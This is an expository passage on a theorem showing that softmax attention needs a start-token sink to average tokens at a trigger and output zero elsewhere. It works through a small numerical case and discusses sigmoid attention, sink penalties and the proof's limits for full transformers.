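Ran-Milo's 2026 theorem shows that softmax attention does need a sink for one kind of task, averaging the preceding tokens at a trigger and outputting zero everywhere else. A small case shows why. Suppose that the head weights tokens equally at the trigger, so that each token's value has to reproduce its content. Consider an ordinary token right after the start token, with content of length 1, and allow an error of 0.01:

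1. The start token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value has a length of at most 0.01.
2. At the next position, the output also has to be within 0.01 of zero. The start token can cancel at most another 0.01, so the ordinary token's contribution can have a length of at most 0.02.
3. Its value has length 1, so it can receive at most 2% of the attention. The remaining 98% or more must go to the start token.

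The general theorem covers longer texts and doesn't assume equal weights. Ran-Milo notes that its proof also works for other attention functions if the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never increases the weight on another. Sigmoid weights divided by their sum meet both conditions, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that sinks returned when they added that division. Without the division, sigmoid weights can all approach zero, so the proof doesn't apply.

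The theorem also limits what penalties on sinks can achieve. Ran-Milo suggests that a model penalized for attending to the start token may perform no-ops less well or build an equivalent sink elsewhere. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues gave the extra key a large fixed value, some heads shifted to the first token.

The proof does not require massive activations, because the start token has a single coordinate of size one that the attention matrices can learn to recognize. The task requires only that the head output nothing on most inputs and something useful on others, so it does not need tags, a bias or protection from mixing across many layers.

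The theorem covers only models made entirely of attention layers, so a full transformer might also solve the task without a sink. A feed-forward block after the head could in principle detect that the current token is not the trigger and subtract the unwanted average. Training a model with such blocks on the same task, while limiting attention to the start token, would show whether it can learn this solution.
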